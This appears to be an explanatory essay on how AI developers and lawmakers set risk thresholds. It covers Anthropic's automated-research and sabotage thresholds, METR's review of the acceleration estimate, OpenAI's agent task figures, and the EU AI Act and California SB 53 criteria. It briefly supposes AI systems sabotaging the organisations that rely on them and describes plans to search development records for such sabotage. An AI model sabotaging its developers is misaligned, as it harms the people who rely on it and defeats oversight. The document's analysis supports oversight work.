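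OpenAI's threshold for hacking describes only ability, but it refers to "hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI can't attack a power grid to test a model, so its staff have to reason from simulated networks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains how the company concluded in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It relied on a few days of tests and experts' assessments, announced its conclusion the next day, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. "Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than proof, and it gave OpenAI a warning before the public had access to the model.

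Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this odd. He understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with hacking in practice.

One of Anthropic's thresholds explicitly depends on adoption. It covers AI systems that could sabotage an organisation, but only if they are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model might meet the threshold when running a company's servers but would not on an isolated computer. That makes sense for this danger, because a model can't sabotage systems it can't reach. But it means the developer has to repeat the assessment whenever its staff give the model more access, even if the model hasn't changed.

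### When the laboratory's staff are the gatekeepers

A model that does AI research well could help build a better model, which could help build a still better one. Developers call this recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can hardly observe it, because the work happens inside the companies. Their staff decide which tasks to give the model, whether its work is good enough and whether the model has crossed the threshold.

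Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This resembles the feasibility questions in the survey of AI researchers, because it can be met without anyone losing a job. Anthropic does not think any released model is near this point, and described Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for these staff.

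The second way is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic's policy gives an example of the arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of $3\times 3 = 9$. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of

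$$9\times 9 = 81 .$$

So doubling the pace is far more than raising the yearly gain from 9 to 18. It also differs from doubling each researcher's productivity, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers.

A revision in July 2026 made this second test depend even more on circumstances. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools offset this by doubling it. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the overall pace would be unchanged. It would count the threshold as met if the same tools doubled the pace in a year without a shortage. Anthropic draws this distinction because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is little evidence of that. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

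The second test can also miss a capable model that hardly anyone uses. If Anthropic's managers distrusted a highly capable model and kept it out of research, the model would not speed up progress. The first test could still detect its ability, which is a good reason to have both tests.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has also asked employees whether a model could do a colleague's job. The question came from an older threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In April 2026, it published 18 employees' answers about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with the respondents would have lowered these numbers, as it had after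 the previous survey.

With only 18 people, the results are imprecise. If the 18 had been a random sample of the staff, one yes would be compatible with anything from almost nobody to about 27% of the staff agreeing. The follow-up conversations are a bigger problem. They can correct the answers of people who misread the question, but if interviewers only go back to those who said yes, the corrections can only move the result away from the threshold. Interviewers would need to question some of those who said no as well.

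Employees also have biases. An engineer may not want to call their own job replaceable, while an enthusiast may mistake a helpful tool for a replacement. To remove some of this bias, managers could review a month of work from several new researchers and one AI agent without knowing which was which, though they could probably identify the agent by its speed.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold, but acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case that its models at the time posed very low risk from automated research. Staff opinion had therefore not settled whether the risk was low, though METR's conclusion doesn't mean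 that it was high.

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI counts the tasks its agents complete. It announced in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set and defined the goal, and did the measuring. It reported that people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

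The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the rate varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

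Because of this variation, the average depends on what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they hand over only these two kinds of task. If 39% are training checks, the average is 46%. If researchers then make training checks 80% of the total, the average becomes

$$0.8\times 79\% + 0.2\times 25\% \approx 68\%,$$

although the agents are no better at either task.

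Growing trust can have the opposite effect. For example, agents' success rate might rise from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. If this encourages researchers to cut the share of easy tasks from 80% to 30%, the average success rate falls from 68% to 55%, even though the agents have improved on both kinds of task. According to the September post, OpenAI's researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement. Restricting the figures to tasks of two to four hours helps, but tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty.

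Review also affects the recorded success rate, because a tired researcher who accepts code with a hidden fault records a failure as a success. The maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, which shows how large this effect can be. A company could separate the causes by running each new model on a fixed set of old research tasks and having reviewers grade the results without knowing which model produced them. This would also exclude the effect of researchers getting better at writing instructions, which the live figures include.

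Spending also affects the result. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day. Over 250 working days that would be nearly $6 million, so a university team that couldn't spend that much might get much less research out of the same model.

### A factor of two

The autumn 2026 dispute over Anthropic's research threshold shows how an effect can be open to interpretation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible".

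METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. This is formally below the doubling that the rule requires, but the gap matters very little in practice because the uncertainty is far larger.

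METR's own investigation took 11 weeks. Its researchers studied internal test results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

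Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Anthropic therefore controlled both the models and much of the evidence about them. To its credit, it let an outside organization assess its work and say what kinds of evidence were missing.

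A developer's decisions about what to release can also hide acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the published models alone are consistent with a pace that hardly changed apart from one jump. The steady acceleration appears only when Anthropic's internal models are added to the graph. An outsider who relied on released products could have reached the wrong answer even with careful work.

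On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

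### Early and late warning

Anthropic's policy allows it to act on a doubling that it observes or expects. Zinner defends acting on an expected doubling because a company that waits for a series of test results to show that progress has sped up will make its safety decisions late, after the research behind the speedup is finished. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

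If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date METR considered, its announcement came almost four months later. At twice the old pace, that time would bring as much progress as nearly eight months did before. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic doubted that the company had crossed the threshold that early, so the delay may have been much shorter or zero.

OpenAI's highest threshold for AI research has the same two parts, which its framework calls a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than the best people. The lagging indicator is that each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, for several months in a row. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before this indicator was met.

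An expectation can be wrong, however, and is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company might also have reasons to announce a threshold early, because fast progress is both a risk that a prospectus should disclose and something investors like to hear about.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to plans such as recording all critical AI development work and searching the records for sabotage by people or AI systems. If the company acts on a forecast that turns out to be wrong, it will also have spent money on protection it didn't need yet. But waiting too long is harder to undo, because the company may be unable to reconstruct what its systems did. This favours acting on the forecast and then publishing the measurements as they come in.

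### Business users in Europe, revenue in California

Lawmakers need rules that courts can apply to companies that may not cooperate, so they have relied more on quantities that officials can count. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

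A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model whose abilities *or impact* are equivalent. An annex lists the criteria for that decision: the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, test results, number of registered end users, and reach in the European market. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

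California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, ten times the European figure. Every developer of such a model must publish certain information when it releases a new one, and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

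California uses a company's revenue to determine whether it must have capability thresholds, but lets the company choose where to set them. The company's safety framework must explain the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

Three invented models show how these rules work. Assume that all of them are on sale in both places.

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
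|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | among the best | weak | among the best |
| Operations used in training | $2\times 10^{26}$ | $3\times 10^{24}$ | $8\times 10^{24}$ |
| Business users in the EU | 40 | 60,000 | 40 |
| Developer's revenue last year | $30 million | $2 billion | $30 million |
| European Union | systemic risk, presumed from computing | high reach presumed, but the Commission has to designate it | systemic risk if an assessment shows its ability |
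| California | frontier model, but not a large developer | not covered | not covered |

The strong Model P has hardly any customers, but the computing used to train it brings it under both laws. Its developer does not have to publish a safety framework in California because it earns too little. The weak Model Q could face the European duties because of its reach, but California's law does not cover it, even though its developer earns $2 billion. Model R is as capable as P, but its developer found a way to train it with less computing. It is the most worrying of the three because its ability cannot be inferred from anything that can be counted. The European duties can still apply to it if somebody tests its ability.

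Counting users makes sense because some harms grow with use. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, a service with a million conversations a day produces ten cases daily, while one with a thousand produces a case about every three months. For harms like this, a mediocre model with a huge audience deserves more attention than a highly capable one with 40 customers.

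Revenue thresholds serve a different purpose, which is to limit the burden on small companies. Revenue is almost no guide to danger, but a company with 15 employees can't easily staff a safety department, and strict duties might leave only the largest companies in the market. User numbers and revenue are also easy to verify, since companies already keep customer records and accounts. An official can check them without deciding whether a model could replace a virologist.

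The case for basing thresholds on the number of users is much weaker for catastrophic misuse, because a single customer may be enough to cause it. A model that could help design a new pathogen would be as dangerous with 40 business users as with 40,000 if one of the 40 wanted to use it for that purpose.

Both measures also come late. A model has no users before its release, and California's threshold uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that starts selling in January 2027 and passes $500 million in revenue by June would not become a large developer until January 2028. Until then, it might use its strongest model mostly inside the company, with no duty to send the state summaries of the risk.

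Training compute gives an earlier warning, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But it still measures effort, and efficient methods like Model R's make it less reliable every year. The Commission can amend the European thresholds and add benchmarks as the technology changes. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state law's definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature. Raising the compute threshold would exempt ordinary models as training gets cheaper, but it would also exempt more models like R. Lowering it would cover more of both, so only a test of what the models can do would separate them.
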